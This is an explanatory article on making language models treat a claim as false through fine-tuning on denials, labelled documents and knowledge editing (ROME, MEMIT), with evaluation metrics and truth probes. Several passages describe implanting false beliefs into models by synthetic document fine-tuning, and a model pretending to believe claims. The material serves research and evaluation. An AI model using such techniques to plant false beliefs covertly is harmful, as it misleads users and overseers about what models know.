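# Teaching language models that a claim is false by fine-tuning and knowledge editing

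## What does it mean to teach a language model that a claim is false?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Most of what a model can say about the world comes from the text it was trained on, some of which is wrong or out of date. Teaching a model that a claim is false means changing the model, by further training or a targeted edit, so that it goes from treating the claim as true to treating it as false. The model should then answer "no" when asked whether the claim is true, and it should not rely on the claim when answering other questions.

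The example throughout is Velmora, an invented island state whose capital is Ostrel. When asked for the capital of Velmora, a language model outputs "Tarsk". The false claim to remove is "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk".

The model's answer may come from a mistake in its training text, or Tarsk may have been the capital until the government moved last year. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) motivate *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* with both problems, explaining that models carry incorrect and outdated knowledge because their training data are static, and that retraining a model to update it costs too much. Models also need to learn correctly from text that reports falsehoods without endorsing them. Newspapers print corrections, fact-checkers quote the rumours they debunk, and histories of science describe abandoned theories. A developer who trains a model on an article debunking the Tarsk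 story wants the model to learn that the story is false. Some researchers are also interested in AI safety, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe control over a model's factual beliefs as a possible way to improve it.

### How training changes a model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, every word here counts as one token. The model passes text through layers of small processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model's predictions are wrong. Post-training then adapts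 the model to particular uses.

The quantity that pre-training reduces is the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})$$

Here $x_{1:k}$ is the text so far, $x_{k+1}$ is the token that comes next, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that token. A next token adds about 3.9 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.02, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. So training raises the probability of whatever token comes next in the text.

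The loss does not depend on whether the training text is true. For any given opening words, it is lowest when the model's next-token probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, which *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines as the empirical next-token distribution. Suppose "The capital of Velmora is" occurs 100 times, followed by "Tarsk" 97 times and "not" three times. The loss is then lowest for a model that gives "Tarsk" 97% and "not" 3%, whichever city is actually the capital. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the related point that statements in pre-training text are not labeled as true or false.

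Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. Its most common form keeps the original next-token loss, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses; only the size and quality of the dataset differ. This matters when teaching a model a denial, meaning a statement that a claim is false.

Fine-tuning a model on the sentence "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk" raises the probability of "not" after "The capital of Velmora is" and of "Tarsk" after "The capital of Velmora is not". Because the probabilities of all possible next words sum to one, raising the probability of "not" usually lowers that of "Tarsk" in the same position. The training text doesn't contain the question "What is the capital of Velmora?" The model's answer to it changes only because the same weights produce it, and the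 loss doesn't determine the direction of the change, since either direction fits the training sentence. If the weights come to reflect the meaning of "not", the model will stop answering "Tarsk", but if they mainly come to link "Velmora" with "Tarsk", it will become more likely to give that answer.

### Text in the prompt and text in training

If a note in the prompt (the input that the model receives along with a question) explains that Tarsk is not the capital, a good model will very probably answer accordingly. The note doesn't change the model's weights, though, so a new conversation without it starts from the old answer. Training on the note does change the weights, and because the note is absent when the question is asked later, it can affect the answer only through that change.

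Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared putting facts in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same facts, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of their datasets, taken from earlier work by other researchers, contains one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in a sentence that opens with "Daphne Barrington" and identifies her as the director of a certain film. The test reversed this order, giving the model the description and comparing the probability it assigned to the right name with the probabilities it assigned to three wrong ones. With the entire training set in the prompt, the model got nearly everything right. After simple fine-tuning on the same set, its accuracy was close to zero, which is worse than guessing.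 The fine-tuned model always preferred wrong names that had appeared as completions during training, whatever the description.

The gap is sometimes narrower. When the facts formed a connected body of knowledge (a hierarchy of animals and objects, all under nonsense names), fine-tuning alone beat chance on reversed questions. When the researchers had a model write rephrasings and inferences from the training set and added these to the fine-tuning data, results on the celebrity test rose to about the level of prompting. None of this involves denials, but it makes a model's handling of a sentence in the prompt a poor guide to what it will do after training on that sentence. The particular error is also worrying for denials, since "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk" has "Tarsk" as its completion.

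One advantage of changing the weights is that the change lasts. Slocum and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, treat false claims as true. They tested both a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is fine-tuning on many machine-written documents that all support one claim. With either method, the model used the false claims in related tasks. When a second model argued against the claims over four turns, the prompted versions often abandoned them, while the fine-tuned versions mostly maintained them, except where the claim was absurd.

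### Four ways to teach falsity

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on denials, which can be worded in many ways, such as "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk", "Tarsk has never been Velmora's capital" and "People who name Tarsk as the capital of Velmora are mistaken". These sentences are short and leave little doubt about what is false, but they leave open which city is the capital.

Another approach is to train on documents that carry a false label, a warning that the text is untrue. For example, the label might appear above a two-page travel guide to Tarsk that describes the parliament, the ministries and the embassy quarter as if Tarsk were the capital. Slocum and colleagues put such labels at the head of fine-tuning documents. One was a generic line describing the text as "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer one added a summary of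 the false story and pointed to the specific parts that were wrong. A human reader would probably heed the warning. But fine-tuning treats every sentence of the travel guide as text to predict, so it repeatedly raises the probability of the affirmed version (the claim without its denial or label). It always does so with the warning earlier in the text, whereas a user who later asks about Velmora will not type the warning first.

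Knowledge editing is meant to change what a model says about one chosen fact without training on whole texts or changing anything else. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses the common notation, in which a fact is a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, and an edit replaces the old object with a new one, $o^*$. The old triple for Velmora is (Velmora, capital, Tarsk), which has no element that can express "not".

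One can get around this by putting the "not" into the sentence used for the edit. Liu and colleagues did so with facts such as the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, editing models with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". For Velmora, the edit would use the words "The capital of Velmora is not", and its edit target, the word the edit should make the model produce, would be "Tarsk". Methods such as ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite the weights at a chosen place in the network, can make this kind of edit. The approach is awkward because it teaches the model to produce the word it should reject, and only the "not" before that word makes the sentence a denial.

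The remaining option is to skip negation altogether and teach a fact that excludes the claim. The triple (Velmora, capital, Tarsk) becomes (Velmora, capital, Ostrel). This is what knowledge editing normally does, and fine-tuning can do it too. In one of their experiments Slocum and colleagues replaced the usual temperature for baking a cake, 350°F, with 450°F. (They were implanting a falsehood, but the procedure is the same for a correction.)

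Teaching a model a replacement for a claim implies that the old claim is false only if both can't be true. Replacing the capital of a country, for example, assumes that a country has only one capital, but South Africa has three. People can also speak more than one language, so teaching a model that someone speaks Italian does not teach it that she doesn't speak French. Replacement also requires someone to know the right answer, and a debunked rumour may not have one. For example, an article can show that a minister did not take a bribe from a certain company even if no other company paid a bribe.

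### What the model may answer afterwards

After a developer uses one of these methods to train or edit a model against the claim that Tarsk is the capital of Velmora, the model may deny the claim when asked, answer that it does not know, or give the true capital, Ostrel. It may also still affirm the claim, which counts as a leak. Its response may change with the phrasing of the question.

The right answer to "What is the capital of Velmora?" depends on what the model was taught. If the training replaced Tarsk with Ostrel, the right answer is "Ostrel". If the model was trained only on denials, or on the labelled travel guide, that training taught it nothing about Ostrel. Unless it learned the name in pre-training, its best reply is that the capital is not Tarsk, but it does not know what the capital is.

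Models do not give that sort of reply as often as they should. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, because on most tests a guess sometimes earns points and "I don't know" does not. So a model that has learned only the denial may well name a third city, which would be a mistake about Velmora but not a leak.

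It is tempting to count every answer other than a leak as a success. This sets the bar too low, since a model can fail to affirm a claim without denying it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give a definition that makes the difference exact. Write $\phi$ for the claim, $\neg\phi$ for its negation and $K$ for what the model took from its training. Then, for that model,

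- $\phi$ is true if $P(\phi \mid K) \geq \zeta$;
- $\phi$ is false if $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \geq \xi$;
- $\phi$ is neither if both probabilities fall short of their thresholds, $\zeta$ and $\xi$.

A model does not affirm a claim if the first condition fails, but it denies the claim only if the second holds. With both thresholds at 0.8, a model that gives 0.3 to "Tarsk is the capital" and 0.5 to "Tarsk is not the capital" neither affirms nor denies that Tarsk is the capital. The two figures need not sum to one, because a model can lack support for both a claim and its negation. This is presumably the case for sentences about places that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," one of many that the researchers made up.

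They also found some sign of the distinction inside the models. In 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights each, they trained probes (simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activations) to sort statements into true, false and neither. The direction in the activations that marked true statements was not the exact opposite of the direction that marked false ones. If falsity were only the absence of truth, one axis should have been enough. The statements were all short English sentences about simple relations, negated only with "not", so it is uncertain how far this carries over to messier claims.

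Deleting a claim from a model and teaching the model that the claim is false can have different effects when a user brings the claim up. If a developer successfully deleted everything the model had stored about the capital of Velmora, the model would stop naming Tarsk unprompted. But if a user then mentioned in passing that Tarsk was the capital, the model would have no stored information to contradict the user and might accept the claim. A model that had learned that Tarsk is not the capital could correct the user.

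A model may also answer "no" because it is biased toward that answer. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested models on statements posed as multiple-choice questions, the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, called too many statements false. A model with that bias might reject Tarsk before it was taught anything about Velmora, so its "no" after training is evidence of learning only if it answered differently before.

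Answers that change with the phrasing are the hardest to classify. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law (Newton's law is an inverse square). The model used the false law when solving physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that made the same claim. A model taught that a claim is false could be similarly inconsistent. It might answer "no" when asked whether Tarsk is the capital of Velmora, but book the delegation into a hotel near the parliament in Tarsk when asked to plan a state visit to Velmora.

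## How can one tell whether a model has learned the denial?

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk". The quickest check is to type "The capital of Velmora is not" and see whether the model continues with "Tarsk". If it does, the model can reproduce its training sentence, but it might still answer "Tarsk" when asked what the capital is. Other checks take more work and catch more of these failures, but none catches them all.

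### Completing a sentence

Knowledge-editing research relies heavily on sentence-completion tests, which take few resources to run and can be scored automatically. Researchers give the edited model the opening words of a sentence and measure the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They usually report three scores: efficacy, which tests the exact wording used in the edit; generalization, which tests paraphrases of that wording; and locality (or specificity), which tests facts that the edit should not have changed.

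Take an edit that replaces the old object $o$ (Tarsk) with the edit target $o^*$ (Ostrel). If $p_i$ is the prompt used in edit $i$, and $P$ is the probability that the edited model gives to a word, a common definition over $N$ edits is

$$\text{Efficacy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[P(o_i^* \mid p_i) > P(o_i \mid p_i)\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Generalization uses the same formula with reworded prompts, such as "Velmora's capital city is". Locality turns the inequality round and uses $M$ prompts $q_j$ about other subjects, for which the old object is still correct:

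$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[P(o_j \mid q_j) > P(o_j^* \mid q_j)\big]$$

For example, if an edit changes a model's answer for the location of Velmora's central bank from Tarsk to Ostrel, its answer for the national museum should still be Tarsk. Researchers often combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which a single low score reduces sharply. An editing method with 100% efficacy, 90% generalization and 10% locality has a harmonic mean of about 25%, compared with an ordinary average of 67%.

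A stricter kind of efficacy counts an edit as successful only if the target is the most probable next word of all:

$$\text{Exact-match efficacy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[o_i^* = \arg\max_w P(w \mid p_i)\big]$$

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues use exact match for their main results and leave the comparison of two probabilities to an appendix. The two measures can disagree. Suppose that after the edit, the model gives "located" a probability of 0.45 as the next word after "The capital of Velmora is", "Ostrel" 0.20 and "Tarsk" 0.05. The edit passes the comparison because "Ostrel" is more probable than "Tarsk", but it fails exact match because the model would write "located". An edit that passes exact match always passes the comparison, since the most probable word is also more probable than "Tarsk".

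A model can pass even the exact-match test and still often give the old answer. If it assigns "Ostrel" a probability of 0.50 and "Tarsk" 0.40, the edit passes both tests. But chatbots often choose words at random in proportion to their probabilities, and one that did so here would name Tarsk in two answers out of five.

Scoring programs often check answers of several words by teacher forcing, which can inflate the score because the program feeds the model the correct earlier words before checking each later one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with letting the model continue from its own words, mistakes included. Every editing method scored lower without teacher forcing, and the weaker methods lost the most.

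Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that a model's teacher-forced accuracy was almost the same whether or not its own answers agreed with the dataset. They put 2,000 questions used to test locality to an unedited copy of Meta's Llama-3-8B. A second model judged that its free answers agreed with the dataset on only about a third of the questions. Teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the ones where it disagreed. Teacher forcing supplies the earlier words of the expected answer, so a model given "Massachusetts" can guess "Institute of Technology" without knowing anything about the person whose employer is in question. Requiring the full answer word for word was no better. Even on the questions where the judge found agreement, the model passed just 0.5% of the time, because an answer such as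 "MIT" does not match the full name.

Their alternative for locality drops the dataset's answers and compares the model with itself before and after the edit. The simplest measure they consider is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-word probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_w P_{\text{before}}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{before}}(w)}{P_{\text{after}}(w)}$$

It is zero if the edit changed nothing for that prompt, and it grows as the probabilities move apart.

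All the efficacy formulas assume that the edit target is the right answer. With a denial, "Tarsk" is right after "The capital of Velmora is not" and wrong after "The capital of Velmora is". A model that outputs "Tarsk" after any mention of Velmora would get full marks for efficacy, and for generalization too if every paraphrase contained a "not". Liu and colleagues therefore also test the opposite wording, where the target is wrong, and subtract:

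$$\text{Rectified efficacy} = \text{efficacy} - \text{share of wrong-wording prompts that still yield the target}$$

The model that always outputs "Tarsk" gets $100\% - 100\% = 0$.

### Asking in both wordings

The answer to a true/false question doesn't contain the edit target. In the same paper, the researchers joined each prompt to its edit target and asked the edited model whether the resulting statement was true. For most editing methods, models judged the statements correctly far less often than they produced the target. On one dataset, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT produced the target 93.4% of the time but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly.

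That gap is hard to interpret, though, because every statement contained the edit target, so the right answer was always "true". A model that answered "true" to everything would have scored 100%, and one inclined to answer "false" would have scored badly regardless of what it had learned. Some models favour one label, so a true/false test needs both true and false statements.

Multiple choice has a similar weakness, because a model that always picks option A gets half of the two-option questions right if the order of the options is random. But it has an advantage for testing denials. A model that has learned only that Tarsk is not the capital can still reach Ostrel by elimination if those are the only two options. A correct choice is therefore no evidence that the model knew about Ostrel beforehand.

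A better question set pairs each question with its negated version. Suppose the developer taught a model only the denial, and nothing about Ostrel. The table below shows how three imaginary models answer four pairs of questions. The denier treats the claim as false throughout. The repeater has memorised "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk" and completes that sentence correctly, but answers everything else as it did before training. The yes-sayer agrees with every question and adds "Tarsk" to any sentence it has to complete. A cross marks a wrong answer.

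| Question | Right answer | Denier | Repeater | Yes-sayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: "The capital of Velmora is" | not Tarsk | not Tarsk | not Tarsk | Tarsk ✗ |
| Complete: "The capital of Velmora is not" | Tarsk | Tarsk | Tarsk | Tarsk |
| Is Tarsk the capital of Velmora? | no | no | yes ✗ | yes ✗ |
| Is it true that Tarsk is not the capital of Velmora? | yes | yes | no ✗ | yes |
| True or false: Velmora's capital city is Tarsk. | false | false | true ✗ | true ✗ |
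| True or false: Velmora's capital is some city other than Tarsk. | true | true | false ✗ | true |
| An ambassador must live in Velmora's capital. Should she rent a house in Tarsk? | no | no | yes ✗ | yes ✗ |
| An ambassador must live in Velmora's capital. Should she rent a house outside Tarsk? | yes | yes | no ✗ | yes |
| **Correct answers** | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| **Pairs with both answers correct** | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

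The repeater would get full marks if a developer used only the completions, as would the yes-sayer if the developer used only the negated questions. If all eight are used but scored separately, the yes-sayer scores higher than the repeater, even though the yes-sayer has learned nothing about Velmora. Scoring by pair fixes this, because no fixed answer is right for both halves of a pair, and a model that guessed "yes" or "no" at random would pass only one pair in four.

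The repeater's six wrong answers are consistent with each other, because they all treat Tarsk as the capital, and each one is a leak. The yes-sayer's answers contradict each other. Its four wrong answers are also leaks, because a user who asked only those questions would be told that Tarsk is the capital, but they come from a habit of agreeing that more training about Velmora might not change.

A model that had learned to reject every claim about capitals would answer these eight questions exactly as the denier would. Adding "Is Oslo the capital of Norway?" and its negation would distinguish the two. Editing researchers measure locality for the same reason.

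### Testing how deep a belief goes

Most of the questions in the table mention the claim outright. People who use a chatbot to plan a trip or write a program usually don't, and they may argue with its answers. Slocum and colleagues built tests that cover these situations. They define belief depth as the degree to which an edited fact behaves like one the model learned in pre-training, and they divide it into generality, robustness and internal representation. They designed the tests for implanted falsehoods such as the 450°F cake. To test a denial, the developer instead checks whether the old claim stays out of the model's answers.

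Generality is the use of a fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it. Slocum and colleagues test it in three ways:

- Downstream tasks have the model do a piece of work for which the fact matters, such as writing the code for a smart oven. For Velmora, the task could be an itinerary for a state visit.
- Causal implications are questions about a consequence of the fact that never mention the fact itself. The researchers asked about heat safety in bakery kitchens. A Velmoran version might ask where a journalist should live to cover the country's parliament.
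- Fermi estimates are rough calculations whose result depends on the fact. A bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, and so on how hot they run. A developer could ask how many nights foreign delegations spend in Tarsk's hotels each year.

Indirect tasks are closest to how people use a model, but their results are the hardest to interpret. An itinerary that starts in Tarsk is not necessarily a leak, because Tarsk might have the only international airport. Other answers may avoid the subject completely.

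To test robustness, the researchers ask a plain open question about the fact, then repeat it under pressure. In one version, they open the system prompt with "You were just finetuned on something false" and instruct the model to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model reads a text that contains the implanted claim and has to identify what is false in it. They also use the four-turn debate with a second model, and they let a model reason at greater length before answering to see whether it changes its mind. In a context comparison, the model reads a long description of a world where the claim holds and another of the real world, and decides which is more likely to be true.

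To adapt the critique test to a denial, the developer shows the model the travel guide that treats Tarsk as the capital and asks what is wrong with it. The question implies that the guide contains a mistake, so the model might guess. Asking the same question about a guide with no mistakes would show how often the model invents one.

Researchers use pressure tests because a model that is only pretending to believe a claim can also do well on direct questions. Slocum and colleagues showed this by telling a model to pretend that false claims were true. It did well on the open and multiple-choice questions, but its support for the claims fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. It also dropped many of the claims in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm.

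A model that gives up the denial after four turns of argument may never have learned it, or it may have learned it and then been too easily persuaded. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a related problem in detecting deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that a prompt can set off role-play, but can also appear to change what the model believes. When Slocum and colleagues gave an unmodified model a fictional web page supporting a false claim, it often adopted the claim, although it had answered correctly without the page. A developer can get some idea of which explanation is right by running the same debate about Oslo. If the model also backs down about Oslo, its failure on Tarsk is weak evidence about the training.

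Smith and colleagues recommend varying the situation and watching how the behaviour changes, as people do with animals. They describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second, simpler explanation looks more plausible. Similarly, if a model answers "no" only when a question closely resembles the training sentences, the answer looks more like a reflex than a denial.

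### Using a model to mark the answers

A program can mark "yes" and "no" but not a two-page itinerary. Slocum and colleagues give that job to a judge, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The judge receives a description of the world according to the false claim, a description of the real world, the question and the answer. It then decides which description the answer fits better, or marks the answer as ambiguous. The researchers discard the ambiguous answers. If $A$ answers treat the claim as true and $D$ treat it as false, then

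$$\text{belief rate} = \frac{A}{A + D}$$

Discarding answers makes sense when they contain no evidence either way, but it can distort the belief rate. Suppose that out of 100 answers about Velmora, 10 treat Tarsk as the capital, 30 treat it as not the capital and 60 are ambiguous. The belief rate is 10 of the 40 unambiguous answers, or 25%, although only 10% of all answers treat Tarsk as the capital. If further training made 20 of the 30 denials ambiguous, the belief rate would rise to 50%, even though the number of answers treating Tarsk as the capital had not changed. Reporting all three counts avoids this problem.

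The number of discarded answers can also differ a lot between the models being compared. Some of the implanted claims concerned events after the model's training data ended. On open-ended questions about these claims, the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned one about a fifth of the time. The reported scores cover only the remaining answers.

The results also depend on the judge's instructions. For causal implications, an answer that doesn't mention the false claim counts as agreeing with the truth, on the grounds that a model without the false belief would have no reason to bring it up. For Fermi estimates, such an answer counts as ambiguous unless it contains specific true details. The first rule would be too lenient for testing a denial, because a model that had learned nothing from its training would get credit for every answer that didn't mention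 Tarsk.

Wrong answers that aren't leaks are also hard to score. On open questions, the judge must mark an answer as ambiguous if its invented details fit neither description. An answer that named a third city as the capital of Velmora might be left out of the count, even though a developer would probably want to know about it. If the training taught only the denial, there is no true capital to put in the second description. The judge would need separate categories for naming Tarsk, rejecting Tarsk, naming another city and not answering.

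### Looking inside the model

The activations that a probe classifies are the numbers that a model's units output as it processes a text. Slocum and colleagues trained what they call standard truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They used 200 statements that put things into categories, some correctly and some not. Calling a Colombian airline a company would be a true statement, for instance, and calling it a plant a false one. They recorded the activations $h$ in one of the middle layers at the last token of each statement, and fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

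$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

was high for the true statements and low for the false ones. They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about an implanted claim, once with the false answer filled in and once with the true one. An implanted claim counted as believed only if the probe got both the wrong way round, marking the false answer as true and the true answer as false. After training on a denial, the developer would hope to see the probe mark "Tarsk" as false.

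A probe's errors can come from the probe rather than the model. When the researchers tested their probe on ordinary chat exchanges instead of multiple-choice questions, it labeled many of the false claims as true even in the unmodified model. The probe also had only two outcomes, true and false, without the "neither" category of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes.

The standard probe tests whether a claim looks broadly like other true statements. An adversarial probe is a harder test because researchers train it specifically to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. If the probe can't pick out a false fact it wasn't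 trained on, the researchers conclude that no single direction in the activations separates that fact from genuine knowledge. This conclusion applies only to the layer they examined and only to differences that a linear probe can find.

Even if the probe picks the fact out, the model may not disbelieve it, because the probe will use any difference that works. The researchers' machine-written documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and when they analyzed one of the probes, they found that it relied partly on how normal or unusual something seemed. They included the 20 implanted true facts to limit this sort of error. These facts came from the same kind of documents, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting recent training on synthetic text. When the researchers left them out, the probe identified more of the falsehoods.

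The same thing could happen with Velmora. After training on hundreds of denials, the activations for "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk" might stand out because the model has so often processed "Tarsk" alongside "not" and "mistaken", or because it processed those sentences recently. To check, the developer could add true statements about other invented countries to the training data, written in the same style and with as many negations. If the probe marked those as false too, it would be detecting the style of the training text.

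Even a probe that detects falsity shows only that the information is in the activations, and the model may not use it. If the probe marks the claim that Tarsk is the capital as false, but the model still sends a state visit there because it treats Tarsk as the capital, the false claim has leaked into the answer the user reads.

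## How do ROME and MEMIT write a fact, and where does the word "not" go?

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact by rewriting a single weight matrix in a model. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) changes thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several matrices. Both methods are meant to replace one answer with another, such as Tarsk with Ostrel, but a developer can also give them "The capital of Velmora is not Tarsk". What happens to the "not" depends on where in the sentence the method makes the change.

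Both methods work on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the text, and each layer adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from a feed-forward network, which handles each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the last token's final hidden state. In a left-to-right model, attention can't use later tokens, so a token's hidden state can reflect only the text up to that token.

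### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME. They first looked for the hidden states that matter most when a model recalls a fact, using a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

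1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which usually makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, for one token at one layer.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer $o$:

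$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The researchers averaged this over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, completed correctly. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Traced separately, the feed-forward networks accounted for up to 6.6 points at that token and attention for 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers take in a subject's name and output stored facts about it, which attention in later layers carries to the end of the prompt.

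Some prompts don't fit the average. For one about Windows Media Player, the important token was "Windows", the first in the name. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) also cites earlier research in which causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. But Meng and colleagues had some direct evidence for their choice. They tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token, and it worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token. The choice of token affects what happens to "not" more than the choice of layer does.

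### Writing one fact with ROME

Each feed-forward network has two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers called the key, $k$. The second, $W$, turns the key into the network's output, $m = Wk$. ROME changes only $W$, at one layer.

Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a store that returns a value for each key. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are the keys that arise in ordinary text, and the columns of $V$ are the values $W$ should return for them, then $WK \approx V$. Writing a fact means adding a new pair, $k_*$ and $v_*$, while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible.

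To find the key for Velmora, ROME runs the model on short texts that end with the name, each with a different random opening, and averages the keys at the name's last token:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject's name, $x_j$ is one of $N$ random openings, and $k(\cdot)$ is the key at the last token of the text. The openings make the edit less sensitive to the text before "Velmora". Without them, the combined score for efficacy, generalization and locality fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

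The value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which list of numbers means "has Ostrel as its capital". ROME finds one by trial. It feeds the model the prompt $p$, "The capital of Velmora is", and replaces the feed-forward output at "Velmora" with a trial vector $z$. It then keeps the weights fixed and adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

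$P_z$ is the model's probability with $z$ in place, $P$ is its probability without it, and $o^*$ is the edit target, "Ostrel". The first term falls as "Ostrel" becomes more likely. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises changes in how the model continues the prompt $p'$, "Velmora is a", so that the model still treats Velmora as a country. The $z$ that minimises the total is used as $v_*$.

It remains to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$. ROME assumes that the old matrix was the least-squares fit to the existing pairs, which means that $WKK^T = VK^T$. Minimising the same squared error under the condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives $\hat W KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$, where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be determined. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, gives

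$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Putting this into $\hat W k_* = v_*$ determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the output the edit needs minus the output the old matrix gives, and the denominator is a single number that scales this difference. The researchers cannot list every key a model has ever used, so they estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processes Wikipedia articles. They only need to estimate $C$ up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels out.

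Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to see the arithmetic. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (1,2)$. The old output for $k_*$ is $(1,0)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$. The denominator is 1, which makes $\Lambda = (0,2)$ and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

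The new matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,2)$, as required, and still turns $(0,1)$ into $(0,1)$. A key that partly resembles $k_*$ gets part of the edit. For any key $k$,

$$\hat W k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The key $(0.8, 0.6)$ has $\alpha = 0.8$, so its output changes from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0.8, 2.2)$. An edit to Velmora can therefore reach a reworded question about Velmora, but it can also spill over onto a neighbouring country with a similar key. The matrix $C$ limits the spill by weakening the edit along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. For example, if $k_*$ were $(1,1)$ and ordinary keys had large second entries, so that $C$ was diagonal with entries 1 and 4, then the key $(0,1)$ would get 20% of the edit, compared with 50% if $C$ were the identity matrix.

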